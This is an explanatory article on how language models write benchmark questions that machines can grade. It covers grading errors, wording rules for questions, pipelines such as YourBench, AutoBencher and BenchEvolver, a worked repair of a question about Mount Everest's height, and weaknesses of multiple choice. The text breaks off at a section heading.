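# Writing benchmark questions with language models so that the answers can be graded automatically

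## What does a machine need in order to grade an answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many language models to compare them. People used to write nearly all of these questions, but language models now write a growing share. They can write so many that nobody wants to mark all the answers by hand once ten or twenty models have responded to each question. A machine therefore has to do the marking as well, and how reliably it can do this depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

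An *item* is one test question together with its reference answer and any grading instructions. The *reference answer* is the standard for judging responses. The *writer model* is the language model that writes the items, the *answering model* is the language model under test, and the *grader* is the program or language model that marks a response right or wrong. One model can have several of these roles. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used six writer models (eight for one of the tests) to produce 16,669 items, each with a question, a reference answer and metadata such as the question type and declared difficulty. Panels of ten or more answering models, including some of the writer models, then gave about 152,000 responses to the items that survived filtering.

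### Why models now write the questions

Human-written tests become less able to separate the best models over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the highest level observed. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they took the top five scores and divided the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap. The result was below about 0.6 for 29 of the benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends on how their formula handles test size. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, the formula treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes large tests look more saturated than they would with ordinary standard errors. With the full question counts, the benchmarks keep nearly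 the same order, but most move to a different class, usually a neighbouring one.

Benchmarks that are easy to grade by machine are among those going out of date. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that the familiar recipe of text-only tasks, easily graded output and problems that take an expert several hours is obsolete. Its representative example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It is hard to predict how long a new test will remain useful. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

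A saturated benchmark can sometimes be regraded instead of replaced. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored released runs of eight benchmarks for AI agents and traced much of their saturation to pass/fail grading. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best agents have different contest scores but tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. Partial credit brings the differences back, but it relies on tasks that produce a quantity, such as a contest score or a speedup, and a factual question with one right answer doesn't produce one.

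Publishing questions on the web also means that they or close variants can enter the text on which later models train, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Keeping the questions private seems the obvious defence. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

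Replacing a worn-out test by hand is slow and expensive. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, 61 people who held or were pursuing doctorates wrote the questions for GPQA. Two other experts tried each question, and then three skilled non-experts with web access each spent nearly 40 minutes on it. That last check alone took about two hours of skilled labour per question, for a test of fewer than 600 questions. The University of Sydney (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a later test across many academic fields. Its makers rejected every question that a leading model could already answer.

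A writer model removes much of this labour. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system of cooperating agents that takes a plain-language request, searches for suitable existing datasets, and writes the question, the reference answer and, if the format needs them, the options. They used it to make 16 tests of 200 items each. Human reviewers judged 96% to 100% of the items in each test to be correct. The reviewers had help from GPT-6.1 Sol, the same model that had written the items, so they may have missed the kinds of error that model tends to make. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which used older and mostly smaller writer models, about 11% of items failed the filters. The two results are not directly comparable, because the agent system had already repaired or discarded its bad drafts before the human review.

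### Grading as a membership test

Grading has the same logical form whoever writes the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this form using sets in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question *Q* has a set *A* of correct responses, which is a subset of all the finite outputs a model could produce. The answering model returns one response, *R*, and the grader must decide whether *R* belongs to *A*. This assumes that *A* is well defined, meaning that every possible response to *Q* is either correct or not.

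If *A* has a single member, a machine only needs to compare the response with the reference answer, character by character, after simple clean-up such as removing stray spaces. This method, called exact match, suits a question whose only correct response is the letter C.

Most questions have many correct responses, but exact match accepts only one member of *A* and marks the rest wrong. For example, it rejects "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2", even though the two are equal. A mathematical value can be written in infinitely many ways, although a program that can do algebra will often recognise two of them as equal. Ordinary language is harder, because a fact has too many paraphrases to list in advance.

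Even short mathematical answers can be hard to grade automatically. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that the model has to present its answer in a form that a program can parse, and the program has to recognise equivalent expressions. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, avoids most of this difficulty by including only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that SymPy, a software library for algebra, can represent. This restriction narrows the choice of problems.

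A single reference answer can represent all of *A* only when all correct responses are equivalent. Chandak and colleagues give the counterexample of a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) containing a cycle. Infinitely many graphs qualify, so comparing a response with one stored example is almost no help in grading it, but a short program can check for a cycle. In such cases the machine needs a test for the property and no reference answer. Epoch AI has used this principle to build a collection of unsolved mathematics problems for which a program can check proposed solutions.

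Most test questions have no such program, so the format of the item has to make *A* manageable. A multiple-choice item shrinks the set to one member by listing the options and asking the answering model to pick one. A numeric item restricts responses to numbers and defines the set by a reference value, with a tolerance if some imprecision is acceptable. A short-text item uses one reference phrase to represent every phrase with the same meaning, and usually a language model decides whether the response matches it, a method called answer matching. A long-text item describes the properties of good responses in a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a grader uses to score the answer.

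Zheng and colleagues graded multiple-choice answers by exact match, short answers by numeric or symbolic comparison where it applied, and the rest with a language model and a rubric. They dropped items that none of these methods could verify. About 22% of the responses needed the language model.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can mark a response outside *A* as right, which is a *false acceptance*, or mark a response inside *A* as wrong, which is a *false rejection*. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that false acceptance inflates the scores of weak systems and false rejection deflates scores, but it does not measure either effect.

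The size of the distortion follows from a formula that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use in their survey of 58 studies of automatic graders. Let *a* be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, *r* the share of right responses that it rejects, and *p* the true accuracy of the answering model. The average score is then

*a* + (1 − *a* − *r*) × *p*.

One survey includes two graders for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A grader that followed fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If two models had true accuracies of 80% and 40%, the rule-based grader would score them at about 72% and 36%, and the language model would score them at about 74% and 54%. The language model's score for the better model is closer to the truth, but its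 scores halve the gap between the two models. Its error rates are those of one particular grader, and recent language models that compare a response with a reference answer do far better on such problems.

The formula also assumes that the grader is equally likely to misgrade any right response, and equally likely to misgrade any wrong one. Then the better model stays ahead as long as *a* and *r* add up to less than one. But a grader that often rejects correct answers written as decimals will lower the score of a model that tends to use decimals, which can change the models' ranking.

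Rule-based graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the responses these graders accept are correct, but the graders accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct responses. On general science questions, that average falls to between 35% and 58%. Acceptance rates also depend on the grader's settings. When reference answers were rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

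*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 responses that the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Language models tend to accept too many answers when they grade, so the true rate of false rejection was probably lower than this figure suggests. False rejections were most common when the answer was a list or a string of words, but they also occurred in multiple choice, when the answering model wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter.

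### "How tall is Mount Everest?"

News outlets have printed different figures for the height of Mount Everest, even though the question seems to have one short answer that anyone can look up. On 8 December 2020 Nepal and China jointly announced a height of 8,848.86 m, which Wilkinson (2020), in *Mount Everest is more than two feet taller, China and Nepal announce*, gives as 29,031.69 ft. Rounded to the nearest whole unit, that is 8,849 m or 29,032 ft. Oman Observer's *New height of Mount Everest is 8,849 metres* (2020) uses the rounded figure in its headline, but its text gives 8,848.86 m and 29,031 ft, the latter evidently truncated rather than rounded. South Asia Time's *The new official height of Mt. Everest is 8,848.86 metres* (2020) gives 29,032 ft.

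A response of 8,848 m can be defended both as the new height without its decimals and as the height that Nepal recognised before the revision.

Suppose a model writes a question about the height of Mount Everest and stores "8,848.86 m" as the reference answer. Exact match will reject "8,849 m" and "29,032 ft", and it will also reject "8848.86 metres" unless the clean-up step handles commas and unit names. These rejections happen partly because the question doesn't specify the precision, unit or format of the answer.

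One problem is that the question doesn't specify the unit, the precision, or what counts as the top of the mountain. China's earlier official height, about 8,844 m, was more than four metres below the new one because Chinese surveyors had measured the rock and left out the snow and ice above it, according to the Oman Observer. That height is therefore correct under one reasonable reading of the question and wrong under another. Each reading has its own set *A*, so *A* is not well defined here.

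The correct answer can also change. A 2019 item that gave Everest's height as 8,848 m was correct at the time, but from December 2020 a grader using it could mark the official height wrong. Earlier surveys had also produced different figures. One published in 1954 put the height at 29,028 ft, which many countries and map publishers still used when Wilkinson wrote, and a satellite survey in 1999 put it at 29,035 ft. Khimlal Gautam, who led the Nepalese survey, told Wilkinson that surveyors look for the "most probable value" and cannot find an exact one. An answering model trained on texts from several decades has been exposed to all of these numbers, and a response of "8,848 m" does not show whether it comes from an old source or is a shortened version of the current figure.

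Finally, several near-equal values can be right at once. For example, 8,848.86 m, 8,849 m and 29,032 ft are all acceptable heights for Everest, even if everyone agrees to measure the snow-covered summit as of December 2020. A numeric comparison handles this better than a string comparison if the item has a sensible tolerance. But the height of the bare rock differs from the official height by only about 0.05%, so a generous tolerance would also accept that height, which answers a different question.

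A more capable grader would help mainly with near-equal values. For example, a language model can recognise that 29,032 ft and 8,849 m describe the same height. But if the question doesn't specify the summit or the year, the model cannot work them out, and only a more exact question can fix that.

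## How is a language model made to write questions with one right answer?

A grader cannot fix a vague question such as "How tall is Mount Everest?", so the people who set up the writer model have to prevent vague questions. They can put rules about wording into the prompt, give the model a text to work from, and discard drafts that break the rules. The reference answers need a separate safeguard, because a model that writes both questions and answers from memory will sometimes get an answer wrong, and even a precisely worded question is useless if its reference answer is wrong.

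### Rules for the wording

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give a compact list of rules. FACTS Parametric, one of the tests in this collection from Google, contains 2,104 questions that models have to answer from memory. Every question must meet five criteria:

- It concerns a single fact and has no second part.
- It has only one distinct correct answer.
- It states or strongly implies the type of answer (such as a person, a place or a date) and how detailed the answer should be.
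- Its answer is a short name, number or term. Yes/no questions don't qualify because a model can guess the answer, and long answers are harder to match with a reference answer.
- Its answer does not change, or the question contains a *time anchor*, which is wording that fixes the date or period, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

The goal is for each question to have one correct answer, and the other criteria mostly help achieve this. For example, a response to a two-part question can be half right, which a grader that only marks responses right or wrong can't record well.

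*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applied similar rules to human writers. Its test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions. A writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. The question had to specify "which city" or "which company". Similarly, writers had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". This is probably the easiest of the rules to follow, since the writer only has to replace an open question word with a phrase that names the type of answer.

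Wei and colleagues also restricted the questions to objective knowledge. This rules out words such as "important", "best" or "most famous", because two people can disagree about the answer without either being wrong. Such words are easy to miss when the rest of the question is exact. For example, if a question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with certain letters, several physicists may fit the letters, and no reference work ranks them by fame. "Longest" and "earliest" are safer, provided that everyone measures the same thing.

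Published examples don't always follow the rules. One question in FACTS Parametric is "cristian mijares record", and its reference answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The question doesn't specify a sport or a date, the answer has three numbers, and another fight would change the answer. The question "triphosgene boiling point (°C)" is better for grading because it specifies the unit, and its reference answer of 206 °C comes with an acceptable range of 203–206 °C.

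Both examples look like search queries because Cheng and colleagues collected questions that reflect what many users want to know, instead of having a model write them. Language models filtered out the questions that failed the criteria, and three people then checked each remaining question and its answer. The same criteria can go into a writer model's prompt, but FACTS Parametric does not show how well a writer model would follow them.

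SimpleQA shows how many faults remain when people follow such rules and others check their work. During writing, a language model flagged questions with missing units, changing answers or several possible answers, and the writers revised them. A second person then answered each question without seeing the reference answer, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions. After setting aside grading errors and this person's mistakes, Wei and colleagues found faults in 2.8% of these questions. Some were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. Others had more than one correct answer, or reputable sources disagreed about them. An error rate of about 3% is therefore a realistic standard for model-written questions of this kind.

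### From document to item

A writer model can also work from a *source document*, a text that must supply both the question and the answer. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline of this kind and includes the prompts.

The pipeline first converts web pages, PDFs and Word files into text with simple markup, and a vision model adds descriptions of the images. A program then splits each document into passages. It represents every sentence as a vector, a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and measures how similar neighbouring sentences are. Once a passage has reached a minimum length, the program ends it if the next sentence is too dissimilar or would make the passage too long. For questions that draw on several parts of a document, the program also picks passages at random and joins them.

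A passage can be hard to understand on its own, especially if it is a table or begins in the middle of an argument. A language model therefore summarises the whole document, usually in three to five sentences, and the writer model receives the title, the summary and the passage. The writer model must base the question on the passage and use the summary only for context.

The prompt lists ten question types, including factual, true-false, conceptual, counterfactual and open-ended, and the writer model chooses those that suit the passage. If the passage contains only advertising or navigation menus, the model should write no question. The prompt also bans phrases such as "according to the document", because an answering model may never see the document and then couldn't answer a question about "the report's main finding".

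The writer model first analyzes the passage in writing, then returns its items in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. Each item has six fields: the reasoning behind the question, its type, the question, the answer, an estimated difficulty from 1 to 10, and a list of exact quotations that support the answer. Several writer models work on the same passages, and the pipeline pools their items.

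A program then checks whether the quotations really occur in the passage. It uses fuzzy matching, which allows small differences, because models often change a dash or drop a word when they copy. For a quotation *c* and a stretch *s* of the passage, the score is

2 × LCS(*c*, *s*) / (|*c*| + |*s*|),

where |*c*| and |*s*| are the lengths in characters and LCS(*c*, *s*) is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. A perfect copy scores 1. The program finds the stretch with the highest score for each quotation, averages these scores over all the quotations in the item, and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85.

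This threshold catches invented quotations but not small, important errors. If a writer model copies a 100-character sentence about a mountain's height and gets three digits of the height wrong, at least 97 characters still match, so the quotation scores 0.97 or more and passes. Requiring all digits to match exactly would catch this error. Averaging can also let a poor quotation pass if another quotation in the same item is perfect. Even an exact quotation shows only that the words are in the passage, not that they support the answer.

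The last step removes duplicates, which are common when several models write questions about the same passages. A program converts the questions into vectors and groups those with a similarity above 0.9. It keeps one question from each group and weights it in proportion to the group's size. A fact that appears in many models' questions therefore counts for more in the final score.

### How many of the questions were valid?

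Shashidhar and colleagues had people check 2,000 questions that 26 language models had written from recent documents. Three annotators from a trained group of twenty rated each question. A question was valid if at least two of them found it clear, sensible and answerable from the passage and summary alone. On average, about 85% of the questions were valid, even though they had already passed the automatic filters.

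Among writer models, the share ranged from 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini to 81% for Qwen2.5 32B, which still ranked eleventh of the 26. If each model contributed equally, the sample contains only about 77 questions per model, so each share has a standard error of roughly two to five percentage points. The gap between o3 mini and Qwen2.5 32B is probably real, but the order of models with shares of 90% or more could easily be due to chance.

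Models whose questions were more often valid sometimes wrote less diverse questions. Shashidhar and colleagues scored the diversity of each model's questions from 0 to 1, combining the average distance between the questions' vectors with how evenly the questions were spread over topics. The questions from o3 mini were the most often valid but had the lowest diversity score, 0.26. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest, 0.93. One explanation is that o3 mini wrote routine questions about easily identified facts, which are easier to make valid. But DeepSeek V3 scored 0.90 for both validity and diversity, so the trade-off isn't strict.

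These writer models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, as the results of Xiong and colleagues' agent system suggest.

For automatic grading, 85% is probably too high an estimate, because a valid question in this study did not need to have one right answer. The annotators accepted a question about how a man's actions during a robbery had influenced his community's view of him and its sense of security, which a reader could answer from the news story in many different ways. They also accepted a question that asked for both the date of a US Senate vote and the posts of five nominees, so a response could get the date right and one of the posts wrong.

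Such questions suit the grading method that Shashidhar and colleagues recommend, in which language models choose which of two responses is closer to the reference answer. When the researchers made a copy of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they changed the prompt and graded answers by exact match. To get short answers with one correct value, a user would have to make similar changes, such as allowing only factual questions and adding the FACTS criteria. These could go in the prompt's existing field for additional instructions.

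### Giving the writer model private information

A source document can also make questions harder. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoBencher* that a model working from memory may record wrong answers to its own questions and cannot easily write questions that are too hard for itself. They therefore gave the writer model, GPT-4 Turbo, information that the answering models did not have.

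For history, economics and science, this information consisted of Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 Turbo had to write questions that made sense without the article but whose answers the article confirmed. For mathematics, it wrote Python code along with each question, and the code's output became the reference answer. The models being tested answered without the articles or Python.

The articles made the questions much harder. When Li and colleagues withheld them for the economics questions, the best answering models got every question right, and the median model scored 95%. With the articles, the best model scored 68%. Part of this difference may come from the choice of topics, because the system also searches for topics on which models do badly. It proposes several topics, writes a small set of questions about each, and uses the models' scores to choose the next topics.

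Human checkers found wrong answers in about 5% of the questions. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. For the questions based on Wikipedia, the checkers compared each answer with a paragraph of the article or, if that was not enough, with the whole article. This shows whether an answer is correct, but not whether it is the only correct one.

Some of the published examples have several right answers. One is "What was a byproduct of Ford substantially increasing his workers' wages?" The reference answer is that the workers gained the means to become customers. Lower staff turnover is just as good an answer, but a strict grader would reject it. Even the code-based questions can be underspecified. The reference answer for the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails is 0.08333, but the question has no instructions on rounding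 or on whether 1/12 is acceptable.

Vague questions also look hard, because models lose marks for defensible responses. A search for topics with low scores may therefore select topics that produce many vague questions. Li and colleagues had crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia write new questions on the chosen topics. The best model's error rate was lower on these questions than on the model-written ones: 13% against 32% in economics, 27% against 48% in science, and 27% against 44% in history.

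Li and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the topics are hard, since in history and economics the crowdworkers' questions were still harder than those in older tests. But the difference between the crowdworkers' questions and the model-written ones also needs explaining. The crowdworkers may have written easier questions, or some of the difficulty of the model-written questions may have come from their wording.

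### Writing the solution before the question

A program can be an even firmer basis for the right answer than an article, because anyone can run it again. *BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to create new programming tasks from old ones that have become too easy. Each task consists of a problem description, a reference solution in code, and hidden tests with expected outputs. The writer model first changes the reference solution so that the problem needs a different algorithm, then writes a description that fits the new code. Running the code produces the expected outputs.

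In one example, the old task is to count the lists of numbers that have the same differences between neighbours as a given list and whose entries stay within given limits. Every such list is the given list shifted by adding the same number to each entry, so a solver only needs to find which shifts satisfy every limit. Each limit allows an unbroken range of shifts, and the answer is the number of shifts that all the ranges share.

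The new solution replaces the differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The allowed values no longer form unbroken ranges, so the overlap method fails and the program has to work through the bits. The answering models solved the old task in all eight attempts and the new one in four of eight.

The reference solution produced the expected outputs, so the two always agree, but the description might describe a different problem. To check this for contest problems like this one, Wu and colleagues have a model read only the description and write a slow, simple program that tries every possibility. A model also works out the outputs for the public examples from the description alone. If the results disagree, the system tries to repair the task and discards it if that fails.

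With GPT-5.4 mini as the writer model, 97.7% of the accepted tasks were valid, compared with 79.3% when the model wrote the description first. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged validity, and both figures come from attempts to rework the same 65 old problems. The system's record of earlier attempts also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed it but kept the other steps, the share of valid tasks fell to 86.2%.

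*BenchEvolver* covers only programming, including scientific computing. The same order of work should suit any question whose answer a program can compute, which includes much of mathematics. But a program can't compute facts such as the height of a mountain or the winner of a prize. The nearest equivalent for these is to start with facts that someone has already checked and combine them into a new question.

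### Combining checked facts

One such question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each fact is easy to check and has one value, so the combined question has one right answer even if nobody has asked it before.

A program can generate many such questions from templates. One set begins with questions whose answers are whole numbers, such as questions about atomic numbers, ages at death, or the number of seats in a US state legislature, and trivia questions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Other templates ask for something the number identifies, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus that number. A third step can ask for the state's motto or the prizewinner's date of birth.

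This set excludes prize years with more than one winner, because questions about them would have several correct answers. No question uses the same type of template twice, which avoids circular questions such as "Which element has the atomic number of oxygen?" Every template has enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

Each step must also require a separate piece of knowledge. "The 17th US president" doesn't count as a step, because it is practically another name for Andrew Johnson. As a final check, Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions with time to reason. It got 99.7% of the single steps and 96.8% of the combined questions right, and the remaining errors appeared to be the model's mistakes rather than flaws in the questions.

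Checking individual facts matters because an error in any one of them can make the answer to a combined question wrong. If each stored fact is correct with probability *q* and the errors are independent, the reference answer to a question that combines *n* facts is correct with probability of about *q*ⁿ. For three facts, that probability is 86% when *q* = 0.95, roughly the accuracy of the AutoBencher items, and 99% when *q* = 0.997.

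A small disagreement about one fact can also lead to a very different final answer. One question in the set uses the number of Shakespeare's plays to select a US state, then asks how many counties that state has. The number of plays is 37, 38 or 39, depending on which jointly written ones are included. These numbers lead to Nebraska, Colorado and North Dakota, which have 93, 64 and 53 counties. Accepting answers close to the expected number would not fix this. Everest's height would be just as unsuitable as a step in such a question, although it can be the answer to a simple one.

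Another way to combine facts is to replace a name with a description. Cheng and colleagues did this for 932 of the 1,884 questions in FACTS Search, a test for models that can search the web. Their example turns a question about John Lennon's birthplace into one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. But Ono married three times, so the new question has more than one possible answer, while the original had only one. Three people checked every question, and Cheng and colleagues kept only those that all three judged to be correct, to have a unique answer, and to be unlikely to change within five years.

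Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMhops-R1*, build questions about images one step at a time and add a check for shortcuts. If the answer to the current question has its own Wikipedia page, a language model uses that page to write a follow-up question that mentions the answer by name. The follow-up passes only if removing the name makes it unanswerable. "In which year did Isaac Newton, the author of the *Principia*, die?" would fail, because the book identifies Newton without his name. If a follow-up passes, the earlier question replaces the name, so the answering model has to work out both steps.

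Combining facts makes the reference answer more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily make the question hard. Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly all the template questions when it could reason first. The questions are much harder for a model that has to answer immediately. Under that condition, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step questions right.

Longer descriptions have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra, answering without written reasoning, was right in all 20 attempts at a question that named Belgrade. When three substitutions replaced the city's name with a description that began at Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right in only 4 of 20, although the answer was the same.

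Questions can also be hard because they ask about obscure facts. The two-step questions in FACTS Search are about little-known subjects, and the Gemini models of the time answered only 30% of them correctly without web search and 38% with it.

### Repairing the Everest question

The same methods can repair the question about Everest. Given the prompt "Write a short factual question about Mount Everest and give the answer," a writer model might well produce "How tall is Mount Everest?", with "8,848.86 m" as the reference answer. The prompt doesn't require anything more exact, and the answer comes from the model's memory.

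A better prompt would include a news report about the joint announcement by Nepal and China as the source document, followed by instructions such as these:

> Using the attached report, write one question whose answer is a single number. In the question, state the unit, the precision, and any date, organisation or method of measurement that the number depends on. Avoid words that call for a judgement, and do not mention the report. List any other answers that an informed person could defend, and reword the question until only one answer can be defended. Return the question, the reference answer, the unit, the time anchor, the supporting quotation and the grading instructions as separate fields.

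One question that meets these instructions is "What height, to the nearest metre, did Nepal and China jointly announce for Mount Everest in December 2020?"

| Field | First item | Repaired item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How tall is Mount Everest? | To the nearest metre, what height for Mount Everest did Nepal and China jointly announce in December 2020? |
| Reference answer | 8,848.86 m | 8849 |
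| Answer type | none | whole number |
| Unit | only in the answer | metres |
| Time anchor | none | December 2020 |
| Source document | none | news report of the announcement |
| Supporting quotation | none | the sentence that gives 8,848.86 m |
| Grading instructions | none | ignore commas and unit names; also accept 8,848.86; reject 8,848 |

Naming the 2020 announcement settles whether to include the snow on the summit, because the two countries announced a single height. It also keeps the answer from changing, since a later survey cannot alter what they announced. Asking for the height to the nearest metre means that 8,848 m cannot be accepted as a shortened form of the new height. The grading instructions are still necessary because an answering model may ignore the request to round and give the exact figure, an answer that shows at least as much knowledge.

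The repaired question is less natural. Someone curious about Everest would hardly ask about a joint announcement or for the answer to the nearest metre. Wei and colleagues tried to limit this problem in SimpleQA by banning phrases such as "as of 2023", which they thought would make the questions contrived. FACTS Parametric avoids much of it by selecting questions that people really ask, but it leaves out those that are too vague to grade unless a small correction can fix them.

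The repair also changes what the question tests. To answer the original question, a model had to know that the official height had changed and choose the current one. The new question states the date of the change, which helps a model that has learned both heights choose between them. A version that required two decimal places would have a different drawback, since a model that knows the height as 8,849 m would fail it.

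Neither version tests how well a model handles the vague question that people actually ask. A helpful response to that question might give the current height and explain that older figures differ or that some surveys left out the snow, but an item with one short reference answer gives no credit for the explanation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of SimpleQA, since nobody yet knew whether models that do well on short factual questions also get the facts right in long responses.

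## Is multiple choice a sound format for generated questions?

The repaired question about Everest is awkward because it has to spell out everything a grader needs. Multiple choice lets a writer model leave most of this out. "How tall is Mount Everest?" becomes gradable if the options are 8,849 m, 8,611 m, 8,586 m and 8,516 m. The last three are the heights of K2, Kangchenjunga and Lhotse, the next-highest mountains. The options show the unit and the precision, and only one of them could be the height of Everest, whether or not the snow is counted.

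A multiple-choice response is only a letter, so grading takes almost no effort and nobody can dispute the wording. But many existing questions depend on the options. Chandak and colleagues filtered questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, which removed more than half.

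Multiple choice saves less than it seems to, because models write longer responses when they see options. They typically work out an answer first, and if it isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one. Chandak and colleagues found that, across 17 models, multiple choice was no cheaper overall than free responses graded by a language model.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that doesn't know the answer can still pick the right letter. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is

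*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

For *k* = 0.6, this gives 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70% with four options and 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 64% with ten. Guessing has the same effect as a grader that accepts 1/*n* of wrong responses, so it also narrows the gaps between models. Two models that know 60% and 40% of the answers score 15 points apart with four options and 18 with ten.

Solving for *k* gives a correction, which Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, call chance-normalized accuracy:

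*k* = (score − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

The correction for guessing is right on average but doesn't remove luck. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that knows 60 answers has to guess 40 times, and its number of lucky guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.7. The standard deviation of the corrected score is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 if each question has ten options.

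The correction also assumes that the model guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance on the questions it doesn't know. With *k* = 0.6 it would score 80%, and the correction would overestimate *k* as 0.73.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple choice can make a question much easier, because the model only has to tell the correct answer from a few wrong ones instead of producing it. For example, a model can check whether a listed number solves an equation with one substitution, even when finding that number would take a page of work.

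Multiple choice can also let a model calculate a wrong value and still select the correct option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares responses to the same problems with and without options. When a model's code gave a badly wrong value, its multiple-choice response often contained the same value, followed by the nearest listed option.

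Estimates of the total advantage from seeing answer options vary. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 2,100 five-option questions from same-day BBC News reports, then put them to six chatbots with web search. For one further day's questions, they also removed the options and had three language models grade the free responses. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70% and 71%, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. Blind guessing explains little of this drop, since correcting for guessing among five options only lowers 86.9% to about 84%. Help from the options probably explains most of the rest, but some questions may have become too vague without them.

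*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports a larger gap. Of the 27 models tested, those with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because a rule-based program graded the free responses, and such programs reject many correct answers outside mathematics.

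### Answering without the question

The options alone may even give away the answer. *Choices-only accuracy* is a model's score when it is given the options but not the question. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option this way. They used a test's separate training questions if it had them. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

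| Test | Who wrote the options | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | people, mostly for exams | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | people, with wrong options added by GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | experts with help from language models | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| *YourBench*'s copy of MMLU | language models | 25%, assuming four options | 61% | 48% |

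Relative to chance, the trained model did better on the three tests for which language models had written some or all of the options. One of the three, MMLU-Pro, builds on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra *distractors*, or wrong options, to increase the number of options from four to ten. If the trained model could recognise all six additions, it would be left with four options and should score about as well as on MMLU, where it reached 39%. It scored 41%, so the added distractors may have been almost no obstacle to a model trained to spot them.

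The figure for the copy of MMLU could be too high. In *YourBench*, several models write questions from the same passages, so one fact can be the right answer to several questions. If Chandak and colleagues split this test at random, the trained model may have picked some right answers because they also appeared in the training half.

Model-written distractors stand out partly because the right answer often comes from elsewhere, such as an expert or a source document, and can differ from them in vocabulary, detail and length. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, give the example of HellaSwag, a commonsense test that combines human-written answers with model-written distractors and has the highest choices-only accuracy they know of. They recommend using the same writer and the same source for all the options. This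 may not be enough, since language models wrote every option in the copy of MMLU, and it still had the highest choices-only accuracy of the four tests.

### What a choices-only score does not prove

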